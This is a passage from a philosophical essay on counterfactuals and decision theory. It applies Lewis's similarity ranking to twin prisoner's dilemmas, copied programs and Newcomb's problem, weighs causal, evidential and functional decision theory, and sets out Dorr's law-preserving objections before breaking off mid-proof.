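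Lewis thinks that Beth would still have defected, however alike the twins are and however certain they are that they will choose alike. In his words, a player "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted", where "ratting" means defecting. He points out that neither player's choice causally influences the other's. This doesn't quite establish his conclusion, because one event can depend counterfactually on another that did not cause it, as with Dorr's bomb and the flimsy building. Lewis's ranking of worlds supplies the missing step.

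### Four worlds where Anna cooperates

Suppose Anna is on Earth and Beth is on Mars, and they choose at the same moment. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the two planets, so nothing that happens in one room can affect the other until both twins have chosen. They make the same choice because a year ago, before Beth left, they went to the same lecture, and the lecturer convinced them both that one should always take the thousand. Suppose also that the actual world is deterministic.

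Anna could have cooperated in several ways:

- In the Anna-only world, a few extra neurons fire in Anna's brain just before she chooses. She cooperates and Beth defects.
- In the two-miracle world, the same thing happens in both brains, and both twins cooperate.
- In the lecture world, a small miracle a year earlier leads the lecturer to argue for cooperating. Both twins are convinced, and both cooperate.
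- In the lawful world, there is no miracle. The past is different throughout, and both twins cooperate.

Lewis did not compare these worlds in either of his 1979 papers, so the table is a worked application of his priorities.

| World | Beth's choice | Violations of the actual laws | Perfect match with the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna-only | Defects | One small miracle | All of the past until shortly before the choices, and Beth's room until after she chooses |
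| Two-miracle | Cooperates | Two small miracles | All of the past until shortly before the choices |
| Lecture | Cooperates | One small miracle | The past until a year before the choices |
| Lawful | Cooperates | None | None at any time |

None of these worlds contains a big miracle, so Lewis's top priority doesn't separate them. His next two priorities, a larger region of perfect match and fewer small miracles, determine which world is closest.

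The Anna-only world is closer to the actual world than the two-miracle world on both criteria. It has one fewer miracle, and it matches the actual world over a larger region because everything in Beth's room happens exactly as it actually did. The past and the laws in that room are the same, so Beth still defects.

The Anna-only world and the lecture world tie on laws, since each contains one small miracle. But the Anna-only world matches the actual world perfectly for a year longer. In the lecture world, the people in the audience remember a different talk, and the effects of whatever they do differently as a result have a year to spread.

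The Anna-only world matches the facts better than the lawful world does, but it matches the laws less well. It counts as closer only because Lewis ranks a long stretch of perfect match above avoiding a small miracle. So the Anna-only world does better on both facts and laws than the two-miracle world, but not better on both than every world where the twins agree. Someone who thinks the laws should come first can accept the rest of the comparison and still deny that the Anna-only world is closer than the lawful one.

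On Lewis's ranking, if Anna had cooperated, Beth would still have defected, and Anna would have ended up with nothing. Analysis 1 gives the same result because it allows only the differences needed for Anna to cooperate, and a change in Beth is not one of them.

If the twins sat in neighbouring rooms, the extra activity in Anna's brain would very slightly disturb Beth's surroundings almost at once. The region where the Anna-only world perfectly matches the actual world would then be hardly larger than the two-miracle world's. But the Anna-only world would still contain one miracle fewer, and Beth would still defect unless the slight disturbance was enough to change her mind.

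The date of the common cause matters more. Suppose the twins had been undecided until they both received the same advice a few minutes before choosing. A small miracle in the sender's brain could have changed the advice and led both of them to cooperate. The Anna-only world would match the actual world for only a few minutes longer than this one. Pollock's stolen coat example suggested that such small gains should not count. If they don't, the two worlds are tied, and we can say only that Beth might have cooperated if Anna had. The ranking gives a firmer answer when the common cause is far in the past, as the lecture is.

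### Why the agreement carries no weight

Lewis's priorities concern violations of law and likeness in particular fact. Under them, preserving a pattern does not in itself make a world closer to ours, so the table has no entry for the twins' years of agreement. By everyday standards, though, a world where the twins disagree may well be less like ours than one where they agree.

The twins' agreement consists of particular facts about what Anna and Beth each did on each occasion. If we suppose that Anna cooperated this time, we have to change one of those facts, but we can keep all the others, including Beth's choice. To preserve the agreement, we would also have to change Beth's choice, which the supposition doesn't require.

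No law of nature requires Anna and Beth to choose alike. If one did, breaking it would take a miracle. The actual laws govern the particles in each woman's brain, and the two women choose alike only because their brains and experiences are similar. On Lewis's best-system view, a statement about two women's choices is also a poor candidate for a law, because it covers so little of what happens in the world.

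Perhaps there is a more general psychological law that people who think exactly alike, in exactly similar situations, make the same choice. The Anna-only world doesn't break that law either. By the time Anna chooses, the miracle has given her a thought that Beth does not have, so the two no longer think exactly alike.

The lecture explains why the twins agree, but it doesn't make Beth's choice depend on Anna's. In the Anna-only world, the lecture takes place as it actually did, and Beth acts on what she learned there. To conclude that Beth would have cooperated, we have to reason back from Anna's choice to a different lecture and then forward to Beth. That is a backtracking reading, like the one on which there would have been no quarrel if Jim had asked for help. Someone who knows how much the lecture meant to both twins can sensibly use the backtracking reading, but the standard reading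 leaves the lecture as it was.

The answer changes if one person's choice influences the other's. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines an actor who watches someone and tries to imitate him. Suppose such an actor takes Beth's place, sees Anna over a video link before he chooses, and copies her without fail. If a small miracle in Anna's brain makes her cooperate, the actor will cooperate too, given the laws. Making their choices differ would take a second miracle. Beth's choice, however, matches Anna's because of the lecture, which the ranking keeps as it was, so a change in Anna's choice would not change Beth's.

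The correlation still fails in the closest world when many more people think alike. Leslie also imagines tens of millions of voters who are exactly alike in everything that affects whether they vote, so that either all of them vote or none do. If they all vote, one small miracle could have kept one of them at home while the rest voted as before. Keeping them all at home by late miracles would take tens of millions of miracles. One early miracle in some shared cause might do it, but that world would match less of the actual past.

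### Certainty that the other will choose alike

The twins can still expect to agree. Someone who knows that they chose alike, but not what they chose, should accept that if Anna cooperated, Beth did too. It doesn't follow that if Anna had cooperated, Beth would have too. The two claims differ in the same way as the two claims about Oswald.

*Two-boxing is irrational* describes an odd consequence of the distinction for a person who still has to choose between taking one box and taking two, after a predictor has forecast the choice. The person may think, "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it," and think the same about taking two. On the standard reading, the thought about the choice the person will not make is false, even if the predictor is in fact always right. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether this is a plausible account of English, because people often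 give such backward-looking sentences a backtracking reading.

The doubt is reasonable and applies to the twins too. Before choosing, Anna may think that if she were to cooperate, Beth would cooperate, and that if she were to defect, Beth would defect. Both thoughts sound true, but on Lewis's ranking only the one about defecting is. When nobody knows yet which choice Anna will make, it is easy to read "if I were to cooperate" as "if I do cooperate". But Lewis offered the ranking only for the standard reading, so doubts about how often people use that reading do not change what follows from it.

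In *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes a game in which the two kinds of conditional differ especially widely. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If they choose differently, each gets 2 points. If both choose option 1, they get nothing, and if both choose option 2, each gets 1 point. The players are perfect duplicates in identical surroundings in a deterministic universe, and they know this for certain. So each is certain that they will choose the same option and that neither will get 2 points.

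When both players choose option 2, Lewis's ranking implies that if one of them had chosen option 1, the other would still have chosen option 2, and each would have got 2 points. The same holds with the options swapped. Each player can therefore work out in advance that, whichever option she chooses, she would have done better by choosing the other. This is uncomfortable but consistent, because her certainty that they will agree concerns the actual world, while the counterfactual concerns worlds where a small miracle has made the players differ.

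### Whether keeping the laws restores the agreement

The argument that the Anna-only world is closest was weakest in its comparison with the lawful world. On the law-preserving view, worlds with miracles are not among the closest, so it may seem that the lawful world is closer and that Beth would have cooperated after all.

But Anna also cooperates in other lawful worlds. Like Dorr, Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the past might differ very little in such worlds. If Dorr is also right that tiny differences in the past can change what a brain does, one of these worlds differs from ours only microscopically until shortly before the choices. Those differences would lead Anna to cooperate, while Beth would still think and act as she actually did, at least on any scale that matters to people.

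This world and the lawful world in the table both keep every law, so the laws don't determine which is closer. Neither matches the actual world perfectly at any time, so they can be ranked only by approximate match. Lewis gave approximate match little or no weight, but a defender of the law-preserving view has to use it, because there is no other way to rank lawful worlds that differ from ours. By that measure, the world where only Anna cooperates is closer, since it keeps Beth's thoughts and choice as well as the large-scale past. So the law-preserving view can also imply that Beth would still have defected.

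This depends on whether a tiny difference could have changed Anna's choice without changing Beth's. That is plausible for ordinary people. Even identical twins' brains differ in many microscopic details, and a disturbance that changes one twin's choice need not change the other's.

Anna might also be so convinced by the lecture that no microscopic difference would have changed her mind in time. Then she would cooperate only if the past had differed more substantially, as it would have to for a comet to hit Washington. Even so, a lawful world where she alone missed the lecture because of a cold may well be closer than one where the lecturer gave the whole audience different advice. To restore the agreement, a defender of the law-preserving view would have to show that every lawful route to Anna's cooperation either changes Beth's choice as well or departs further from actual history than one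 that does.

### The double behind the mirror

In Leslie's main example, someone crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he puts out a hand, he touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the flesh belongs to his exact double, with left and right reversed. When he waves, the double waves too, and when he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one at another bird.

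Leslie accepts that he does not cause his double to do anything. If a snake creeps up on each of them and both run, each runs because of his own fear. But Leslie thinks that by throwing a stone, he can ensure that his double throws one. He calls this quasi-causation, and it works in both directions, since the double also ensures that Leslie throws. Quasi-causation is supposed to be more than good evidence about the double. Leslie claims that if he were to throw a stone, the double would too, and Lewis's ranking makes this kind of conditional false for the twins.

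His reason is that the double "could not fail to, granted that he really was my double." If we suppose both that he throws and that the other man is still his exact double, then the other man throws too. But the original supposition was only that he throws. The "granted" clause adds to it, much as "in a room without oxygen" added to the supposition that the match was struck. If neither man actually throws, a small miracle in one brain would be enough to make the original supposition true, and the two men would then no longer be exact doubles.

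Leslie attributes the correlation to similar causes, such as similar genes or training, at work in both agents. He insists that quasi-causation does not extend to those causes. If a gene led people both to smoke and to develop a disease, one twin's smoking would not ensure that the other twin had the gene or the disease.

This limit is hard to reconcile with his claim about the double. The causes in the double's half of the universe actually lead the double not to throw. If those causes and the laws had been the same, the double still would not have thrown. So if the double would have thrown, either the causes or the laws would have been different. Leslie can decline to call this quasi-causation, but if he keeps his conditional about the double, he must also accept the one about the double's causes or laws.

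So far, the symmetry has been only a pattern that results from a symmetrical beginning and laws that treat both halves alike. His answer has a better defence if the symmetry is itself a law, because that changes which world is closest. Suppose a miracle occurs in only one brain. From then on, the stone, the footprints, the sounds and the memories in one half have no exact counterparts in the other. Each of these differences violates the law of symmetry, and they keep spreading, until together they are many and varied enough to count as a big miracle. A world with two small mirror-image miracles, one in each brain, has no such violations, so it is closer, and in that world the double throws too.

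Leslie's story is compatible with either description of the symmetry, but on Lewis's own theory of laws, the symmetry is a good candidate for a law. The statement that the two halves are mirror images is short, and anyone who knew it could work out everything in one half from the other. Few regularities would add so much information so simply. So Lewis's ranking may well give the same answer as Leslie about the double, although it gives a different answer about ordinary people who merely resemble each other.

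Whether the symmetry is a law also matters on the law-preserving view. If it is, both men throw in every lawful world where either does. If it isn't, a slight asymmetry in the distant past could lead one man to throw while the other half of the universe stays almost the same.

### Two copies of a program

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaces the twins with software. You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, place the two of you far apart, and give you both identical input, a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can take a thousand dollars or send the other a million.

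Carlsmith argues that the two programs must, as a matter of logic, make the same choice unless a computer malfunctions. If you want some words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you need only write them on yours. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail, however hard you try. He concludes that outcomes in which one program cooperates and the other defects were never available. In his view, you have a kind of control over your copy that does not require causing anything.

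Carlsmith extends this control to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday, stored it where nobody could touch it, and let you choose on Friday. If someone later runs the stored copy on the same input, it will choose as you did. Carlsmith thinks that on Friday you decide what Monday's program would always have done with that input, without changing the program.

These tests show that the programs in fact agree. But each test compares two actual runs, so it cannot show what the copy would have done if a program that actually defected had cooperated. To evaluate that counterfactual, we have to consider a possible world where your program's run ends differently. The same program, given the same input and run correctly, always gives the same output. So if your program actually defects on this input, then in any world where it cooperates, the program is different, the input is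 different, or the computer runs it incorrectly.

A small miracle in one computer is enough to make your program cooperate. It might change a single stored number that the program is using to compare its options, after which the program runs as usual. The other computer is unchanged, so your copy still defects. Making both programs cooperate would require a second miracle, or an earlier one that changed the program before the authorities copied it. The comparison comes out as it did for Anna and Beth. The two programs always agree because they have the same code and the same input, and neither fact is a law of nature.

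The law-preserving view is harder to apply here, because engineers design computers to ignore small disturbances. A slightly higher voltage in a circuit still counts as the same digit, so most microscopic differences in the past would not change a program's output. In a lawful world where only your program cooperates, your computer's hardware or input must differ by enough to change its output. For example, a particle from space could strike a memory chip and flip a digit. To hit the chip, its path might have had to differ only slightly, but for a long time beforehand. If such a lawful world exists, it keeps more of the actual facts than one where both programs cooperate, because the other computer runs as it actually did.

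Carlsmith could object that a program with a flipped digit has malfunctioned and has not made a choice. The objection is fair if the fault sends the command to cooperate directly, as a spasm might raise a hand. It is weaker if the fault comes earlier and the program goes on to weigh its options and act on the result. Lewis's miracle in Anna's brain also comes before the choice, giving her a new thought, and she then chooses in the normal way.

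One could make a stricter supposition, that the same program, running correctly on the same input, cooperates. If the program actually defects, no possible world fits that description, so on Lewis's truth condition every counterfactual with that supposition is trivially true. These include both "your copy would have cooperated" and "your copy would have defected", so the stricter supposition gives no reason to prefer Carlsmith's answer. Getting his answer from it requires a way to reason about what would follow if a procedure had a different output wherever it runs, which functional decision theory tries to supply.

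## Newcomb's problem: which counterfactuals should guide a choice

If we replace Beth with someone who has already forecast Anna's choice, the twins' game becomes Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. You face a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You know all this, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

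| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick adds a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, he must hope that you take both. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that nearly everyone who did left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. You would yourself give high odds that if you take both, you will get only $1,000.

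Nozick found that people divided almost evenly, and that each side thought the other was being silly. The book review *Newcomb's Problem* cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, that found a similar division. About 55 per cent took a side, and about 60 per cent of those chose both boxes.

### Two ways of valuing an act

According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. To find an act's value, you multiply the desirability of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes this as:

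V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S)

Here A is the act, S is a possible outcome, P is probability and D is desirability. If desirability is measured in dollars, the values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for taking one box to have the higher value.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, argue that an act can be good news without having a good effect. In their example, King Solomon wants to commit adultery but fears a revolt. He learns that uncharismatic kings tend to face revolts, that charisma is entirely genetic, and that adultery is a sign of lacking it. Refraining would be good news for Solomon, but it would do nothing to prevent a revolt, so it would be irrational to refrain for the sake of the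 good news.

According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Gibbard and Harper work these out by asking, for each act, what would happen if you performed it. Their rule replaces the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of a counterfactual:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

The expression "A □→ S" is short for "if I were to do A, S would result".

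Let p be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. On the standard reading, the contents of the box stay as they are when we suppose a different choice. For the same reasons as in the twins' case, the closest world where you choose differently has a small miracle in your brain after the prediction and no change in the box. "If I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" is therefore true exactly when the million is there, so its probability is p. The same goes for "If I were to take both, I would get $1,001,000". The values are:

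- One box: $1,000,000 × p
- Both boxes: $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

On the backtracking reading, if you had chosen differently, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and filled the box accordingly. The probability of finding the million is then 0.99 if you were to take one box and 0.01 if you were to take both. With these probabilities, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same values as the evidential formula.

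Two people can accept the same formula and still choose differently because they disagree about which worlds are closest. One keeps the contents of the box fixed and lets the prediction be wrong, while the other keeps the prediction right and lets the contents vary.

### Horgan's argument for backtracking

Terence Horgan defended the backtracking reading for this choice in 1981. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) describes Horgan's argument and the exchange that followed. Lewis had allowed that special contexts might call for a different ranking of worlds, though he didn't think Newcomb's problem was one of them. Horgan thought it was, and he gave top priority to keeping the predictor right, even if the past had to be slightly different.

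Horgan defended this ranking by arguing that worlds where the predictor makes a mistake should not matter to your decision. Before you have any idea what you will choose, you are almost certain that you are not in one of these worlds. You therefore expect to get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, since the other two amounts require a mistake. The backtracking reading leaves out the worlds where the predictor is mistaken. On the standard reading, if the prediction is in fact correct, the closest world where you choose differently is always one where it is wrong.

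Craig supports Horgan with a table from the political scientist John Ferejohn:

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In Ferejohn's table, neither act is better in both columns, so the argument that taking both boxes is better either way no longer applies. With a reliable predictor, taking one box has the higher expected value. But this calculation assumes that the prediction would be just as likely to be correct whichever act you chose. On the standard reading, that is false, because a correct prediction would have been wrong if you had chosen differently. Choosing between the two tables therefore means choosing between the two readings, and Ferejohn's table gives no independent reason to prefer either one.

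### Why Horgan called it a stalemate

Isaac Levi questioned whether the predictor's record supports Horgan's reasoning. Most forecasts of each kind can be correct without the predictor having correctly forecast most of the people who made each choice. Suppose a million people play. The predictor forecasts that ten will take one box, and nine of them do. It forecasts that everyone else will take both, and 90 per cent of them do. So 90 per cent of each kind of forecast are correct. But about 100,000 people take one box, and only nine of them find the million. On average, they get about $90, while those who take both get just over $1,000.

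Horgan replied that, as he understood the problem, the chooser also knows that almost everyone who took one box got the million and almost everyone who took both got only the thousand. Craig thinks Nozick's original description already included these facts. Once they are included, Levi's objection no longer affects the argument.

Ellery Eells accused Horgan of circularity. Horgan had said that you can be confident in the prediction independently of which act you will perform. Eells took this to mean that the prediction would be correct whichever act you performed, which is true only on the backtracking reading. Horgan replied that his claim was about your evidence for the predictor's reliability, which doesn't include any belief about what you will do, and that he could state this without using a counterfactual.

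Eells also proposed a ranking on which the closest world where you act differently differs from ours only in the act and its effects. This ranking would keep the contents of the box fixed, but Horgan objected that Eells had given no independent reason to adopt it. Taken literally, it is also too strict, because it rules out the changes just before an act that the standard reading needs.

Solomon's case is harder for Horgan. If the correlation is strong enough, Solomon can be almost certain that he will either refrain and be charismatic or commit adultery and lack charisma, without knowing which. By Horgan's reasoning, he should ignore the other possibilities and refrain. A common reply, the tickle defence, is that Solomon already knows how tempted he is. If his genes affect his choice only through his desires, his choice gives him no further evidence about his genes. In Newcomb's problem,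 the predictor may have foreseen how you would deliberate as well as what you wanted, so knowing your desires need not remove the correlation. Horgan can therefore treat the two cases differently, but only if Solomon knows his own desires well enough.

By 1985 Horgan had concluded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate", and he put "stalemate" in the title of a paper. He had wanted a reason for choosing one reading over the other, and the reason could not itself depend on counterfactuals. But a two-boxer can refuse to give such a reason and simply hold that people should choose the act that would leave them richer on the standard reading. This position is consistent, and Horgan had no premise that would force her to give it up.

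Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. He argues that when people disagree about how to read counterfactuals, nobody should defend a reading by appealing to more counterfactuals. He also points to a version Horgan described in which taking both boxes leads to the chooser's death. The higher stakes make taking one box much more attractive, but they don't supply the missing argument. If the chooser's fate was already settled and her act has no effect on it, a two-boxer can still say that taking one box would not have saved her. Lewis replied in much the same way to the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", saying that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people.

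Horgan later restated the problem in terms of what is in the chooser's power, without counterfactuals. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes two parallel arguments from Horgan's collected essays. In one, you have no power to make the prediction wrong, so you can get only $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. In the other, you have no power over the contents of the box, so you can always get $1,000 more by taking both. Horgan calls the conflict a "deep antinomy of practical reason". Talking about power doesn't resolve it, because we still have to decide which facts to hold fixed when working out what you can do.

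### A predictor who is right in nearby worlds

Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula can favour taking one box. Suppose the predictor is right in every nearby possible world where you face this choice. Taking one box is ordinary, so the closest world where you do it is nearby. The prediction is therefore right in that world, and you get $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, you get $1,000 in the closest world where you take both, so the formula gives a higher value to taking one box.

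He supposes that the predictor is right in all these worlds because you could hardly trust it otherwise. If you thought it was often wrong in nearby worlds, you would have to worry that it was wrong in yours too.

But "nearby" can describe either a world that, for all you know, is actual or a world that is close to ours on Lewis's ranking. Suppose the predictor works out your choice from the laws and the state of your brain yesterday. You can be sure that no miracle has happened in your brain since then, and therefore that the prediction is right. Yet the closest world where you choose differently may contain such a miracle, which would make the prediction wrong there. So a predictor can be right in every world that, for all you know, is actual and still be wrong in the world used to evaluate the counterfactual.

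Dorst also challenges the inference from "my choice doesn't affect the box" to "the contents would be the same whatever I chose". Suppose he has to decide today whether to visit the zoo. If he went, it would have been true a year ago that he was a year away from a visit, and if he didn't, it would have been false. His choice makes this difference without causing anything in the past, so the inference is not valid in general. But whether he was a year away from a visit is partly a fact about today, unlike whether there is money in the box, so we need another reason to think that the contents would have been different.

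Craig points out that if the predictor were infallible, meaning that it could not be wrong in any possible world, even the standard reading would favour taking one box, because there would be no possible world where you take both boxes and find the million.

### Changing the output of a procedure

In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, you ask what would happen if your decision procedure, given this problem, had the output "take one box" wherever anyone runs it, rather than what would happen if you took one box. A predictor who forecasts your choice by working through your procedure is running it too. If the output were "take one box", the predictor would have got that result yesterday and put the million in the box, whereas if it were "take both", the box would be empty. The theory therefore concludes that you should take one box. The same reasoning implies that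 Carlsmith's two copied programs should cooperate, since if one program's output were different, the other's would be too.

An earlier version, which Yudkowsky presents in *Timeless Decision Theory*, adds such procedures to diagrams of cause and effect. The output of your procedure is a point in the diagram, with one arrow to your act and another to the prediction. To evaluate an act, you change the output and follow the arrows. The theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but agrees with causal decision theory about Solomon. It is sensible to treat the two cases differently, because the predictor may be running your decision procedure, while Solomon's genes are not running his.

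This supposition may be impossible. Which output a procedure gives for a particular input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 7 and 5, so if your procedure actually gives "take both", it could not have given "take one box" for the same input. Lewis's truth condition then makes every counterfactual with that supposition trivially true, as with Carlsmith's programs, so it doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their supposition is impossible and leave open how to work out what would follow from it.

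Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Three of them concern the impossible supposition:

- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard the box would be empty and would also contain a million.
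- Someone who makes the supposition is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic. If arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, their degrees of belief no longer obey the rules of probability.
- It is unclear whether the procedure's outputs for other problems would stay the same. If they could change too, the theory might favour an act here because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

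Schwarz asks why we shouldn't suppose instead that you are the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible because some possible agents take one box, even if they use a different procedure.

A defender can use the diagram to answer the first criticism, because changing the output and following the arrows doesn't require accepting everything that follows from a contradiction. But the diagram is useful only if we know where the arrows should go. If the predictor used a rough model of you instead of your exact procedure, we need to know whether a different output from you would mean a different output from the model. Deciding this without a general rule takes much the same judgment as deciding which worlds are closest.

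Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. They think that whether a way of choosing is rational depends on how well it serves the person who uses it, and people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. Schwarz replies that whether one-boxers do better depends on what we compare. Suppose both boxes are clear and you can see the million. Functional decision theory still favours taking only that box, although taking both would get you $1,000 more.

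Blackmail raises the same issue. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once you are being blackmailed, and that refusing would be insane. He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts. He adds that people can get the same protection in other ways. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay even if they follow causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone.

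### Whether context can settle it

Schwarz agrees with Horgan that when a predictor is highly reliable, people can naturally say, "If you were to take one box, you would get a million." In other conversations, the standard reading is more natural. Holguín and Teitel suggest that this dependence on context also creates a problem for theories that use counterfactuals to explain rational choice.

Suppose the host of the game discusses how the predictor would have foreseen each choice. The backtracking reading of "if I were to" may then be the natural one. Then a friend points at the sealed box and asks what you would be leaving behind, and the standard reading becomes natural again. If Gibbard and Harper's formula used whichever reading was natural at the moment, you should choose one box after the first conversation and both after the second, even though the boxes, your evidence and your desires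 haven't changed. Context can explain why the counterfactuals sound true on each reading, but it doesn't determine which reading should guide your choice.

*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper can avoid this instability by stipulating that their conditionals never backtrack, but argues that this reading alone cannot justify taking both boxes. The argument relies on the principle that an aim we can describe only with a counterfactual can justify an act only if it leads to an aim we can describe without one.

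Suppose a businesswoman's only aim is to make more than her rival would have made in her place. If she thinks he would have made $1 million, her aim becomes simply to make more than $1 million. This gives her a reason to reject a deal worth $900,000, but no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one. Similarly, suppose someone has decided to take both boxes because she wants to get more than she would by taking one. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she thinks she would get nothing by taking it alone, and her aim becomes simply to get more than nothing. But this aim doesn't favour taking both boxes, because her evidence about the predictor still supports "if I take one box, I will get a million".

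A two-boxer could say that she aims to leave none of the money behind, a plain aim that only taking both boxes achieves. But if she cares about that only because leaving the thousand behind would make her poorer, she is still relying on the counterfactual. She can then reject the principle, which is reasonable if she thinks the point of choosing is to make a difference. On that view, you have to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, and a plain description of your aim may leave out that comparison. Someone who thinks the point is to end up with the most money one can expect will find Horgan's reading more natural.

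A reason for using the standard reading in Newcomb's problem also has to hold up in other choices. Elga (2021) tests it in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* with a variant whose payoffs depend on which laws of nature are true.

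## The debate about a law: the case for keeping the laws

Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending L, a simple deterministic law. L is true, but in a public debate Nancy argues that it has isolated exceptions and so is strictly false. There happens to be no glass of water on Frank's lectern.

Dorr asks what would have been the case if someone had given Frank a glass of water. On the miracle view, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly beforehand. But that past and L together entail that there is no glass on the lectern. If there had been one, L would have had an exception, Nancy would have been right, and Frank would have spent his whole career on a mistake. By the same reasoning, if a heckler had shouted that Frank's life's work was a mistake, the heckler would have been right.

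Both claims are very hard to believe, because a glass of water has nothing to do with whether a theory in physics is true. Holguín and Teitel point out that the usual reply from defenders of miracles does not help here, because Frank defends L itself and Nancy's whole case is that L has small exceptions. The usual reply is that the laws would still have held apart from a small exception.

A defender of miracles might say instead that talk of Frank's career prompts an unusual reading on which we keep L fixed. Dorr replies that the claims sound at least as false when the speakers don't know what Frank works on. People also combine the judgment that Frank would still have been right with ordinary facts about the past. Suppose that in each of the last four debates, only the defender of the true view had a glass of water. Someone who remembers this could say that if Frank had had one too, it would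 have been the fifth time in a row that the defender of the true view had one. That remark relies on the earlier debates and on Frank's being right.

This will not persuade someone who has fully accepted miracles, since people may resist these claims only because they believe the laws would have held. Dorr is addressing people who find it plausible both that the past would have been the same and that the laws would have held. For them, the example shows that giving up the laws affects everyday claims about glasses of water as well as claims about physics.

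### Regret and choice

The miracle view also has odd consequences for regret. Dorr imagines that Mary leaves her passport at home and has to cancel a conference talk. While waiting at the airport, she meets Fred, the love of her life. She may still be ashamed of her carelessness, but once she knows she would otherwise never have met Fred, she should be glad she forgot the passport. In general, it seems irrational to wish you had not done something if you believe things you care about would have gone worse otherwise.

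Frank cares a great deal about not having spent his career on a mistake. If he accepts the miracle view, he has what Dorr calls a "sovereign remedy against regret". Whenever he does something foolish, he can tell himself that L would have been false if he had not done it. He should therefore be glad he did it, unless something equally important is at stake.

He admits that the link between regret and counterfactuals is probably looser than this. A reformed criminal can regret a crime even if he knows he would otherwise have committed a worse one. A more cautious principle is that you cannot rationally regret an act if you believe every alternative would have turned out worse. But even this principle rules out Frank's regrets, because on the miracle view L would have been false if he had done anything else. Nolan also observes, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, that people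 who regret something under their control very rarely blame the laws of nature.

Frank's choices also become strange if he follows causal decision theory, because whichever option he expects to take looks best to him. Suppose he has bought ten lottery tickets every time he has left the house, and he expects to do so again today. He is then confident that L would be false if he didn't buy them, so buying them looks best. If he had expected not to buy them, not buying them would have looked best.

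Nancy has the opposite problem if Frank convinces her that L is true. She thinks her career was a mistake and wishes it had not been one. On the miracle view, L would have been false if she had acted differently, so the best option always seems to be the one she is least likely to choose. As soon as she leans towards one option, another looks better, and she stays undecided until she surprises herself by acting. Dorr finds it incredible that learning the truth about counterfactuals could do this to anyone.

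He also mentions an argument by Jeremy Goodman about knowledge. On the miracle view, any true deterministic law would have been false if anything had gone differently. Goodman argues that nobody could know a law that would so easily have been false. So if physicists can know a deterministic law, the miracle view must be wrong.

### Whether a lawful past can stay close

On the law-preserving view, if Frank had had a glass of water, L would still have been true and the past would have been different. This is acceptable only if the difference would have been tiny. If the difference were large, we would have no reason to believe everyday remarks that rely on the past, such as the one about the first gym visit in months.

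A suitable lawful world must stay close to ours until shortly before the supposed event, then quickly become different enough for the event to happen. Lewis doubted, as in Nixon's case, that lawful worlds could stay close for long. Even if some do, the event might not happen in any of them.

Dorr can prove that the first demand is met, given two assumptions. The first is that the dynamics are continuous, as they are in our best deterministic theories. Let *p* be the state of the world at some moment, let Φ(*x*, *p*) be the state that the laws produce from *p* after a time *x*, and let *d* measure how different two states are. Continuity means that a small enough change in *x* or *p* makes as small a change as we like in Φ(*x*, *p*). It follows that for any length of time *t* and any margin ε, however small, every starting state *p*′ close enough to *p* meets this condition:

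d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε, for every x from 0 to t

That is, a similar enough start keeps the two histories within ε of each other for the whole of *t*. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then there are starting states closer and closer to *p*, each of which leads to a history that is at least ε away from ours at some moment between 0 and *t*.
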